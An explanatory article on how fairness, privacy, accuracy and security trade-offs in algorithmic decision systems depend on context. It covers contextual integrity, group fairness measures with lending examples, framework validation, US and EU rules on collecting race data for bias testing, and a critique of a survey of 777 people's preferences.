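# How value trade-offs in algorithmic systems depend on context, and how to validate frameworks that assess them

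## Values, trade-offs, context and validation

Algorithmic systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or help others make them. Employers use them to screen job applicants, banks use them to price loans, and public agencies use them to select benefit claims for checking. People generally want such systems to be accurate, fair, private and explainable, but the right balance depends on the use. For example, someone who applies to work in a care home will usually expect the employer to ask about past convictions, but may find it improper if a bank asks the same question before granting a car loan. The two cases differ in who receives the information and for what purpose.

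Researchers have built structured procedures for judging how well a system serves values like these, but few have been tested in more than one setting, so it is hard to know whether a verdict that holds for hiring would also hold for lending.

### Values and value trade-offs

When a system is being assessed, a value is a property that people consider desirable in it, such as privacy, fairness or explainability. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025), a review of 172 papers, describes values more broadly as drivers of individual and shared decisions. It also notes that guidelines for AI tend to state values in general language, so developers have to interpret them for the system at hand, and different developers may interpret them differently.

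In a value trade-off, serving one value better means serving another worse. The survey questions in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) give typical examples: treating all people equally may require developers to collect more sensitive data, or may make the system's predictions less accurate.

The 2020 United States census shows such a conflict, because it improved privacy for everyone but made the results less fair, mainly to small places. It was the first census to use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published figures so that no single person's data can change them by more than a set amount. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the technique lowered the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34 per cent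 on average. Federal funding depends on these counts, so a small community could lose the money for a road or a school.

### What changes with context

Datta and colleagues define context as the setting in which a technology will operate, including its social, political, institutional, financial and historical influences. To compare systems, it helps to divide context into the application domain, the people affected, the data, the stakes and the rules. A scenario is one concrete application, real or described, in which researchers test a framework or a preference.

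Trade-offs can depend on context in several ways. One is that the meaning of a value changes. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because its jobs are good for the community and another opposes because its pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value, so they might give the same answers to a questionnaire about how much they care for their community.

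The weight people give a value can also change while its meaning stays the same. A film recommender and a cancer test can be accurate in the same sense, yet few people would give up as much privacy for better film recommendations as for an earlier diagnosis. Researchers usually study these weights by asking people, as in a survey that presented such choices to 777 people in four high-stakes settings.

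Finally, the trade-off may be small or absent. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes opportunities as well as trade-offs between explainability, fairness and privacy. Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a template for describing methods that explain a model's output, shows that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the technique. Some models classify a person by looking up the most similar past cases, and an explanation of such a model can reveal those other people's records. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple model around one prediction and reports which features pushed the result up or down. Its fact sheet records almost no leakage of information. That may understate the risk, since Datta and colleagues cite research in which explanations of this general type helped attackers work out whether a given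 person's record was in the training data (an attack known as membership inference).

These distinctions affect which evidence is needed. A survey can show that people rank privacy above explainability in lending, but whether a particular lender has to choose between the two is a technical question that a survey can't answer.

### Contextual integrity: privacy as appropriate flow

The best-known theory that builds context into the meaning of a value is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in her book *Privacy in Context*. For Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows as the norms of its context allow, whereas other theories treat privacy as secrecy or as a person's control over information about themselves. She describes a flow using five parameters: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle, which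 is the condition under which the information moves.

Suppose a care home is hiring a night nurse. The data subject is the applicant, the sender is a public records office, the recipient is the home, and the information type is a list of past convictions. The transmission principle is that the applicant has agreed to the check and that the home will use the result only to fill this post. Most people would accept this flow. Now suppose the home passes the list to a bank where the applicant has applied for a car loan. The data subject and the information type are unchanged, but the sender is now the home, the recipient is the bank, and nobody has asked the applicant. This second flow breaks the norm under which the home obtained the list, even if the bank never shows the list to anyone else.

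A rule that leaves a parameter open is ambiguous. "Only employers may see convictions", for example, does not specify whether an employer needs the applicant's consent. Existing norms are also open to criticism. The theory's criteria are how a norm affects the interests of the people involved, whether it fits wider ethical and political principles, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. A bank that believed that convictions predict default well could argue for a new norm on these grounds, but it would have to justify the norm's effect on people who have already served their sentences.

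Differential privacy is much narrower. Datta and colleagues note that it does not address how an organisation collects and uses personal data. A lender could train its model under a very strict differential privacy guarantee and still violate contextual integrity by asking about convictions.

### Three group measures of fairness

Fairness has an even larger stock of definitions. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical ones, and sort the best-known into three families. In plain words, they require the following of a system that selects people from different groups:

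- **Equal selection rates** (independence): the system selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates** (separation): among people who truly qualify, and among those who do not, the system makes mistakes equally often in each group.
- **Equal meaning of a score** (sufficiency): people with the same score or decision are equally likely to qualify, whichever group they belong to.

The invented example below shows how they can disagree. A lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 32 would.

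| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: applicants approved | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Error: would repay, but refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Error: would not repay, but approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Meaning of "approved": share who would repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Meaning of "refused": share who would repay | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

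The lender is fair by the third measure, because its decisions mean the same thing in both groups, but not by the other two. It is two and a half times as likely to refuse a reliable applicant from group B as one from group A. If the lender equalised selection rates by approving 50 people in group B, at most 32 of them (64 per cent) would repay, and approval would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. If it instead matched group A's error rates, it would approve about 40 people in group B, of whom about 65 per cent would repay.

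The conflict also arises with other numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the lender approves, and *f* the share it approves of those who would not repay. The share of approved applicants who repay is then *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, this share must also differ, unless *t* or *f* is zero.

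Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recount the most famous dispute of this kind. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about what fairness is, which is a dispute about values even though it was expressed in mathematical terms. The measured rates may also be inaccurate, because COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. False arrests therefore raise a group's rate, while undetected crimes are not counted.

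### Assessment frameworks and validity

An assessment framework is a structured procedure for judging how far a system serves a set of values. Some frameworks are checklists, and one arranges its values in a circle. All of them need operationalisation, which means translating an abstract value into something observable or measurable. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide this process into four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people without technical training, including those the system affects, debate what the instruments should measure.

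Poor operationalisation causes harm. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that measures "employee quality" by past salary, which carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into its hiring. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18 per cent of the patients selected using one such model were Black.

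Validation means gathering evidence that a framework measures what it is meant to measure and supports the decisions that people base on it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tie validity to the claim that someone draws from a result, and quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, a checklist may reliably show that a company encrypts its files, but concluding that the company respects its customers' privacy would take much more evidence.

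The first check is **reliability**, which means that the same input gives a similar result on another occasion. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill hardly changes that fast, so something was wrong with the measure.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A measure can miss part of the concept or pick up something else as well. Comparing it with other measures helps to a limited extent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators may agree only because they share the same institutional bias. For example, two risk scores that rely on arrest data will tend to agree even if arrests are a poor guide to crime.

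**Predictive validity** is the degree to which a measure predicts later behaviour or outcomes. If a framework rates one hiring tool as fairer than another, one might expect the fairer tool to draw fewer successful complaints. Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep it separate because a test can predict something useful even when experts dispute what it measures. On the second view, a framework that predicts complaints is useful, but this may not justify calling its score "fairness".

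**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and systems. It is the property most in question when a framework moves from hiring to lending, and Wallach and colleagues argue that users must re-examine validity in every new context. *Validity in Design Science* (Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that present newly designed artefacts, a category that includes frameworks. Every paper included a claim that its artefact was useful, but only 14 per cent included any claim about the contexts in which it would be useful. Some researchers may have had evidence for such a claim but not stated it.

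### User studies and synthetic experiments

Most of the evidence comes from user studies and synthetic experiments. In a user study, people use systems, judge them or choose between them, sometimes working only from descriptions. In a synthetic experiment, researchers run a test under conditions they control, using constructed data, constructed scenarios or simulated worlds. Sokol and Flach give each method its own entry in their fact sheets, which cover 36 requirements under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. They ask for one method or the other, and say that validation should take place "in a setting similar to the intended deployment scenario".

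User studies vary in realism. Doctors might compare a program's explanations of X-ray images with their own, or lay people recruited online might pick the explanation they like best in a simplified task. The second design is cheaper, but the participants are all comfortable with computers and may have little in common with the eventual users. Sokol and Flach also warn that people overestimate how well they understand things, and that merely seeing an explanation for a statement makes them more inclined to believe it. Participants who must choose a favourite will name one even if they find every option useless.

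A synthetic experiment avoids these problems and also lets the researcher build the right answer into the data and check whether the method finds it. Its weakness is that it relies on proxies, which need their own validation. For instance, the depth of a decision tree is easy to compute and may serve as a proxy for how hard the tree is to understand, but someone still has to show that people find deeper trees harder to follow.

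LIME went through both kinds of test. Its developers ran three experiments with simulated users and three user studies, including one in which people used explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. Later studies still found that its explanations were unstable. LIME fits a simple model to randomly sampled data, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Sokol and Flach think this raises questions about the original validation. A simple repeat test, like the one that revealed the problem with the teacher scores, could have revealed this instability earlier.

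## When organisations may collect sensitive data to test for bias

Each of the three group measures of fairness requires knowing which group each person belongs to. A lender that has no record of its applicants' race can't work out how often it refuses reliable Black applicants. But a record of race, health or origin is also a privacy risk, because staff could misuse it or outsiders could steal it. Lawmakers have settled this trade-off differently for different uses, and in the United States the rules for home loans differ from those for car loans.

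### Mortgages and other credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating between applicants by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, national origin and several other characteristics. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may ask for most kinds of information in connection with a loan, but generally not for the applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

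Home loans are the main exception. Since 1977 Regulation B has required lenders to record the race or national origin, sex, marital status and age of people who apply for a loan to buy or refinance a home. In 1989 Congress added a similar duty to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which also covers home improvement loans. The Federal Reserve Board (2003) described the Act as requiring lenders to report the date, amount, purpose and outcome of each application, along with the applicant's ethnicity, race, sex and income. Lenders must include applications that did not lead to a loan, which makes it possible to calculate refusal rates. So if a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage and a car loan, the bank must ask about her race for the mortgage but generally must not ask for the car loan.

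The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) gives the reasons for both rules. The ban rests on the premise that lenders who can't ask about race or record it are less likely to take it into account unlawfully. But in home lending, specific concerns about discrimination in the 1970s led the regulator to conclude that enforcement agencies needed the data to monitor lenders.

The Board twice proposed to lift the ban for other loans. It withdrew the first proposal in 1996 after most commenters opposed it, saying that such a politically sensitive matter was better left to Congress. The second, in 1999, would have let lenders collect the data voluntarily. The Department of Justice, most of the federal financial regulators and many consumer advocates supported it, while most of the industry preferred to keep the ban. In 2003 the Board kept the ban but added an exception for the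 **self-test**, a study that a lender designs specifically to check its own compliance.

A lender that runs a self-test must tell applicants that answering is optional and that the information is only for monitoring. It must keep the answers out of loan files and credit decisions. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must correct the problem. In return, neither government agencies nor applicants can obtain the results, so lenders have less reason to fear what they might find.

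### What lenders and researchers do without the data

The ban has made discrimination harder to study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the research in *Fair Lending* (2008). It found that most studies suggested discrimination may play a role in certain types of non-mortgage lending, but that gaps in the data made it difficult for researchers and regulators to learn more.

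One way around the gap is to send "mystery shoppers" of different races to ask about the same loan. This can reveal how staff treat people before they apply, but it doesn't show how a lender decided on thousands of real applications. To study those decisions, analysts often infer race from data the lender already has.

A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and that 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method multiplies the two figures for each group, giving 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6), or about 73 per cent.

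The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It works poorly for surnames common in several groups and for people who took a spouse's name. The neighbourhood figures come from the census, so the noise added to the 2020 count to protect privacy can make the inference less accurate in small areas.

Errors of this kind don't simply cancel out. For example, a lender might have 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and a method that mislabels 200 people from each group as members of the other. In the first case below, the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. In the second, the mislabelled Black applicants live in wealthy, mostly white neighbourhoods, and the lender refuses only 10 per cent of them. The mislabelled white applicants live in poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the lender refuses 40 per cent of them.

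| | True refusal rate | Measured, errors unrelated to decisions | Measured, errors linked to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30% | 28% | 36% |
| White applicants | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| Gap | 10 points | 6 points | 22 points |

With the same error rate, the estimated gap can be just over half the true gap or more than double it, and a lender without the true data may not know whether its estimate is too low or too high. Instead of assigning each applicant to a single race, analysts can count the applicant above as 73 per cent Black and 27 per cent white. But this is sure to give the right answer only if Black and white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood are refused at the same rate, which analysts can't assume when testing for discrimination.

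Some of the race information in mortgage data is also guessed. If an applicant declines to give their race in person or over video, the CFPB's instructions require the lender to record it based on visual observation or surname. Inference also intrudes on privacy, since it assigns a race to people who did not state one, perhaps by choice.

### The European Union's conditions

European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. They also include health, which isn't on Regulation B's basic list, but not sex, which Regulation B restricts. A European bank can therefore compare its decisions on men and women without relying on an exception, but needs one to compare ethnic groups.

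Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created such an exception for bias testing. It applied to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market. Systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) places the exception within a wider conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

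The exception is now in a new Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted when it deleted Article 10(5). This regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It kept the original conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the provider must also meet all six of the following:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Invented loan applications may show that a model reacts to a foreign-sounding name, for example, but not how often it makes mistakes about the bank's real customers.
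- (b) The provider sets technical limits on reusing the data, and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.
- (c) The provider strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
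- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions apply in addition to ordinary data protection law. They resemble the American self-test rules, because both allow collection for one purpose and bar other uses of the data. But the self-test rules make answering optional for applicants, whereas Article 4a contains no such rule of its own. Optional answers respect applicants' choice but can distort the results if people who decline differ from those who answer.

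The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and widened the exception. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk group, such as tools that score applications for public permits. These added groups may use the exception only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The new text allows them to test for bias but does not require it.

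Moving the exception to Article 4a also changed when it applies. The article is in a chapter that already applies, so high-risk providers can start testing before they have a duty to examine their data for bias. That duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting the wider exception by keeping the test of strict necessity, which the final text does.

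### What changed in American law in 2026

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives its effective date as 21 July. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the ban on asking about race. But the rule changes the legal significance of the answers, because it removes the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Such liability applies when a policy treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more, without a legitimate business justification.

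Suppose a car lender requires five years at the same address, and a self-test shows that this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the old rule, the lender had to be ready to justify the requirement. Under the new rule, the gap alone doesn't put the lender in breach of the federal credit law, so it has less reason to run the test. The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise restricted information to check eligibility for these programmes, so the ban removes one of the few reasons a lender outside the mortgage market had to ask about race.

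The new rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), which Law360 counts as the second (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). States can also set their own rules. Lenders challenging New Jersey's rule argue that a duty to avoid unequal effects pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

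Rules on small-business loans are moving in the other direction, although more slowly than Congress intended when it ordered data collection in 2010. A second CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, keeps the duty to collect data on the race, ethnicity and sex of business owners, and lenders must comply by 1 January 2028. But it drops agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and small transactions, and no longer requires lenders to report prices or reasons for refusal. Researchers will be able to use the data to compare refusal rates between groups, but not to see whether approved owners in one group pay more than those in another. The rule also drops the detailed racial and ethnic subcategories, and their removal could hide differences within a broad group such as Asian owners.

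The table summarises the rules on recording race as they stand in late 2026.

| Use | Collection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US home loans | Required for covered loans | Monitoring lenders |
| Most other US consumer credit | Banned, with a few exceptions such as self-tests | Checking the lender's own compliance |
| US small-business loans | Required for covered lenders, with compliance due in 2028 | Monitoring lenders |
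| AI systems in the EU | Allowed if strictly necessary and under six conditions | Detecting and correcting bias |

### The case for wider collection and the case for restriction

The best argument for wider collection is that a system can disadvantage a group without any record of who belongs to it. Postcodes and employment histories can give a model trained on past loans much of the same information as race. Deleting the race column then hides the disadvantage from the lender without removing it. The premise behind the ban fits a 1970s loan officer reading a paper form better than it fits a statistical model, though it fitted imperfectly even then, since an officer who met applicants in person could see their race.

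Supporters of the 1999 proposal also believed that mandatory mortgage data had improved access to home loans for low-income and minority borrowers. This is plausible but hard to test, because other laws were pushing lenders in the same direction. Collecting data on race doesn't end racial disparities in lending by itself, but nobody could check for them without it. Rouzer, writing for the plaintiffs' side, states that as of 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score and income.

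Opponents can reply that data collected to prevent discrimination can also be used to discriminate. The Federal Reserve Board worried that if lenders could collect the data for any purpose, they might question only some applicants, and that voluntary records without common standards would be unreliable. Some commenters considered the questions intrusive. The Board did not discuss the risk that a later government could change who may use the records, and that the people in them could not then withdraw their answers.

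Separating the data from the credit decision addresses the worry about loan officers quite well, but it does little to protect against theft or a change in the law. Whether to collect the data should therefore depend on the characteristic and the stakes. The case for collecting race in lending is strong, because race is often visible already and an unfair refusal of credit can leave someone without a car or a business. The case for recording sexual orientation to test a film recommender is much weaker, because a leak could do serious harm and a biased recommendation usually does little. Surveys could test whether the public agrees.

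### Scoring fairness when the data are missing

Suppose an assessment framework scores lenders from 0 to 10 according to the gap in refusal rates between racial groups. A mortgage lender can calculate the gap from records it must keep anyway. A car lender that has never run a self-test has no figure to enter. If the framework gives it a zero, it penalises the lender for a lack of data that is largely due to the law. If it leaves fairness out of the total, lenders can avoid a bad score by never testing. The framework should instead report "not measured" as a separate result, and record what else the lender has done, such as sending mystery shoppers.

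When a lender relies on inferred race, the framework should give a range and state how the lender assigned people to groups. In the invented example above, a true gap of 10 points appeared as 6 or 22. A mortgage lender and a car lender may therefore both score 7 based on measurements of very different quality, and ranking them together would hide this difference.

Even with good records of race, an organisation can test for only some definitions of fairness. The mortgage data that the Federal Reserve Board described include lending decisions but not whether borrowers later repaid, so they can be used to compare approval rates between groups, but not error rates or whether a score means the same thing for each group. Even a lender that tracks its own borrowers' repayments can't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

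The legal safeguards also limit who can check a score. An American lender that shows its self-test results to an outside assessor may lose the legal protection that keeps those results out of court. In the EU, condition (d) prevents the provider from handing over the sensitive data, so the assessor may have to rely on results the provider calculated. Condition (e) makes it difficult to repeat the test, because the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. American lenders, by contrast, must generally keep self-test records for 25 months. Under a framework for use in the EU, the provider should therefore run its repeat tests before deleting the data, and keep the code and the group totals as long as the totals don't identify anyone.

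## What 777 people chose in four high-stakes settings

Lawmakers decided when lenders may collect sensitive data, but the people whose data is collected may weigh fairness and privacy differently. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to make choices of this kind. They concluded that preferences depend heavily on context. Their data support this for choices between fairness and privacy, but much less for the other choices they studied.

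### The design of the survey

The researchers recruited participants between April and August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to one of four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. In each setting, one organisation makes decisions about people and another supplies an AI system to help it. In the hiring setting, for example, a technology firm wants a software engineer, and a recruitment firm's AI predicts which applicants will succeed.

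In each setting, about half the participants learned that the AI favours people with brown hair, and that its developer can reduce this bias only by making something else worse. Bosri and colleagues used hair colour as a stand-in for race or sex because they didn't want people's views about real social groups to affect the answers. These participants weighed fairness against four other goals, one at a time:

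- accuracy, which means giving applicants the correct result
- protection against membership inference (the recruitment firm trained its AI on people with criminal records, so an employer that finds out an applicant was in the data also learns that the applicant has a record)
- protection against distribution inference, which means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, in this case the number of women
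- security, which here means that employees can't manipulate the AI to harm applicants with blue eyes

The other half instead read that employees could manipulate the AI to harm people with blue eyes. They weighed security against accuracy, against the same two kinds of inference, and against data reconstruction, in which someone recovers the training records. Each question had about 100 answers per setting.

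All the questions offered four options. These are the ones for fairness and membership inference in hiring:

| Option | Treatment of brunettes | Chance that the AI reveals a criminal background |
|---|---|---|
| i | "strongly favors" | "no chance" |
| ii | "moderately favors" | "slight chance" |
| iii | "slightly favors" | "moderate chance" |
| iv | "does not favor" | "high chance" |

After a pilot, the researchers dropped the neutral answer to encourage people to choose. They counted options i and ii as putting privacy first, and options iii and iv as putting fairness first.

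### What people preferred

The table shows the share of participants who preferred the first goal in each pair. The last column shows the probability of differences at least this large if people in all four settings had the same preferences. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| Preference | Hiring | Prison | Mortgages | Insurance | Difference between settings (p-value) |
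|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 68% | 80% | 75% | 78% | 0.700 |
| Fairness over privacy (membership) | 76% | 63% | 40% | 46% | below 0.001 |
| Fairness over privacy (number of women) | 67% | 73% | 43% | 44% | below 0.001 |
| Security over fairness | 49% | 60% | 67% | 55% | 0.076 |
| Accuracy over security | 72% | 60% | 74% | 68% | 0.119 |
| Privacy over security (membership) | 43% | 51% | 67% | 52% | 0.034 |
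| Privacy over security (number of women) | 53% | 53% | 54% | 59% | 0.632 |
| Privacy over security (data reconstruction) | 49% or 59% | 49% or 59% | 62% | 55% | 0.195 |

In every setting, most people preferred accuracy to fairness. Between 37 and 45 per cent chose the most extreme option, in which the AI strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct. This option may have appealed to people because its errors benefit one group, whereas the fairest option gave "highly incorrect" results to good applicants in general. One participant in the insurance setting reasoned that at least everyone else would get a correct result. The options also gave no numbers, so participants couldn't tell how much accuracy they would lose by choosing fairness. Someone who rejects "highly incorrect" premiums might still accept a system that overcharges one customer in fifty, if it treated all groups alike.

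Whether people put fairness or privacy first depended on the setting. When the AI might expose an individual, most people put fairness first in hiring and prison sentencing, while 60 per cent put privacy first for mortgages and 54 per cent did so for insurance. The insurance result is within the margin of error of an even split, which is roughly 10 percentage points for a sample of about 100 people. The settings fell into the same two pairs when the AI might reveal only the number of women in the data.

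More participants chose security than fairness in three settings, and in hiring they split almost evenly. Participants tended to see bias learned from data as a technical flaw, but manipulation by an employee as deliberate discrimination, which they found harder to accept. But in all four settings, more participants chose accuracy than security. One participant pointed out that it makes little sense to protect a system from manipulation if its results are wrong anyway, because wrong results are what the protection is meant to prevent.

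Before making these choices, participants rated how acceptable they found it for an employee or an AI to assess them. In hiring, 76 per cent accepted an employee and 44 per cent an AI. For mortgages the figures were 73 and 46 per cent, and for prison sentencing 46 and 33 per cent. Insurance was the only setting where the two were about level, at 49 and 48 per cent. The paper's title quotes a participant in the prison setting who worried that an AI would not recognise that someone had changed.

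### How far the choices depended on context

Bosri and colleagues report significant differences between settings for only two of the eight trade-offs, both between fairness and privacy. Their appendix gives a third p-value below 0.05, for the trade-off between security and protection from membership inference, but the main text doesn't count it as significant. Caution is reasonable because, even if preferences were the same everywhere, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. But the third result resembles the one for fairness and protection from membership inference, since people protected privacy most for mortgages and least in hiring on both questions.

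Context may still matter in the other five results. With about 100 people per setting, a gap between two settings generally has to exceed 14 percentage points to be significant. A larger survey might show that the 18-point gap between hiring and mortgages on security and fairness is real. On accuracy and fairness, though, the majority was on the same side in all four settings, and a larger survey with the same wording would be unlikely to change that.

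Even the significant differences are hard to interpret, because the sensitive information changed along with the setting. An employer could learn about a criminal record, an insurer about depression, a court about wealth, and a bank about membership of a minority group. People may have put fairness first in hiring because of something about hiring, or because they think criminal records deserve less protection than other information. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the setting and the information independently, for example by asking some people about a bank that learns of criminal records and others about an employer that learns of depression.

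The question about the number of women is a partial check, because the information at risk was the same in all four settings. The answers still divided in the same way, which suggests that the domain itself matters. In the questionnaire, however, this question came straight after the one about membership, so some participants may have repeated their previous answer.

Self-interest could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers asked participants to imagine being the applicant, but someone without a criminal record may feel they have nothing to lose if the AI exposes one. By contrast, the bank in the mortgage setting could learn whether an applicant belonged to a minority group, and half of the participants there who answered a question about this said that they did. The researchers compared minority participants with others on whether they accepted human and AI decisions, but not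 on the trade-offs, so this explanation remains untested.

Some people in the hiring setting didn't see the leak as a drawback. One worried that if the AI didn't reveal criminal records, the company would hire people who had them. For this participant, option iv offers both less bias and a useful background check, so choosing it doesn't show that they would give up privacy for fairness. In terms of contextual integrity, participants who reasoned this way thought it appropriate for information about convictions to flow from applicants to employers. But unlike in an ordinary background check, the employer in the survey worked out the record from a model without asking the applicant.

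Participants made similar judgements in other settings. In the prison setting, one said wealth is easy to measure anyway, while another said wealth should not affect a sentence. Some people thought knowing the number of women in the data could help a company monitor diversity, but others feared it would reinforce stereotypes.

Participants also used "fairness" more broadly than the three group measures do. Many called an incorrect result unfair whichever group received it, and some saw a privacy leak as unfair because it could lead to discrimination. If a person chooses accuracy because they think wrong results are unfair, the researchers record a vote against fairness. This construct validity problem affects the most lopsided result in the survey.

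### Mistakes in the numbers and options

The main text sometimes contradicts the figures. After the results on security and accuracy, Bosri and colleagues write that participants were broadly willing to accept inaccurate predictions to prevent manipulation, but their figures show that between 60 and 74 per cent put accuracy first.

In the insurance setting, the paper reports that 54 per cent preferred privacy to fairness on the membership question, but the two subgroups it lists, 34 and 27 per cent, add up to 61. The test results in the appendix are consistent with a total of 54. For data reconstruction, the paper gives two different results for hiring and none for prison sentencing, so the table above shows two possible values for each of these two settings.

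An error that looks more serious affects the main test of whether answers to the membership question depend on context. The test uses a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the answers depart from what one would expect if all settings were alike. The published value of 0.377 is far too small to be significant, but recalculating it from the published counts and test results gives about 56, so the difference between settings is real. The paper probably reports the wrong statistic, because 0.377 matches the phi coefficient, a measure of effect size that comes from the same calculation.

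The security questions have a flaw that recalculation can't fix. Option ii describes an AI that is "moderately difficult to manipulate" and slightly inaccurate, while option iii describes one that is "slightly difficult to manipulate" and moderately inaccurate. Option iii is both less secure and less accurate, yet the researchers classified it as putting security first. Someone who wanted reasonable security would sensibly pick option ii, which the researchers classified as putting accuracy first. The results therefore probably understate support for security. In the mortgage setting, 13 of 100 people chose option iii anyway, perhaps because they assumed the options ran in order.

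One mortgage question in the published questionnaire has a further problem. Its last option combines the strongest protection against manipulation with no chance of data reconstruction, so it is better than all the others, but only 29 of 100 people chose it. Either the questionnaire contains a misprint or most participants missed the best answer.

### Wording and presentation

The questions described bias as "favoring" a group. Bosri and colleagues chose this word because harsher language might have pushed people towards the most socially acceptable answer. But the word may also have made the bias seem harmless. One participant wrote that favouring one group is better than marginalising another. In hiring, the two often have the same effect, because giving the only job to a brunette means refusing it to everyone else. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it with a recruiting tool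 at Amazon that favoured men and so excluded women.

The study did not test another wording, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple test would give half the participants the same options with "disadvantages people without brown hair" in place of "favors brunettes". If the preference for accuracy fell sharply in that group, the wording would partly explain the original preference.

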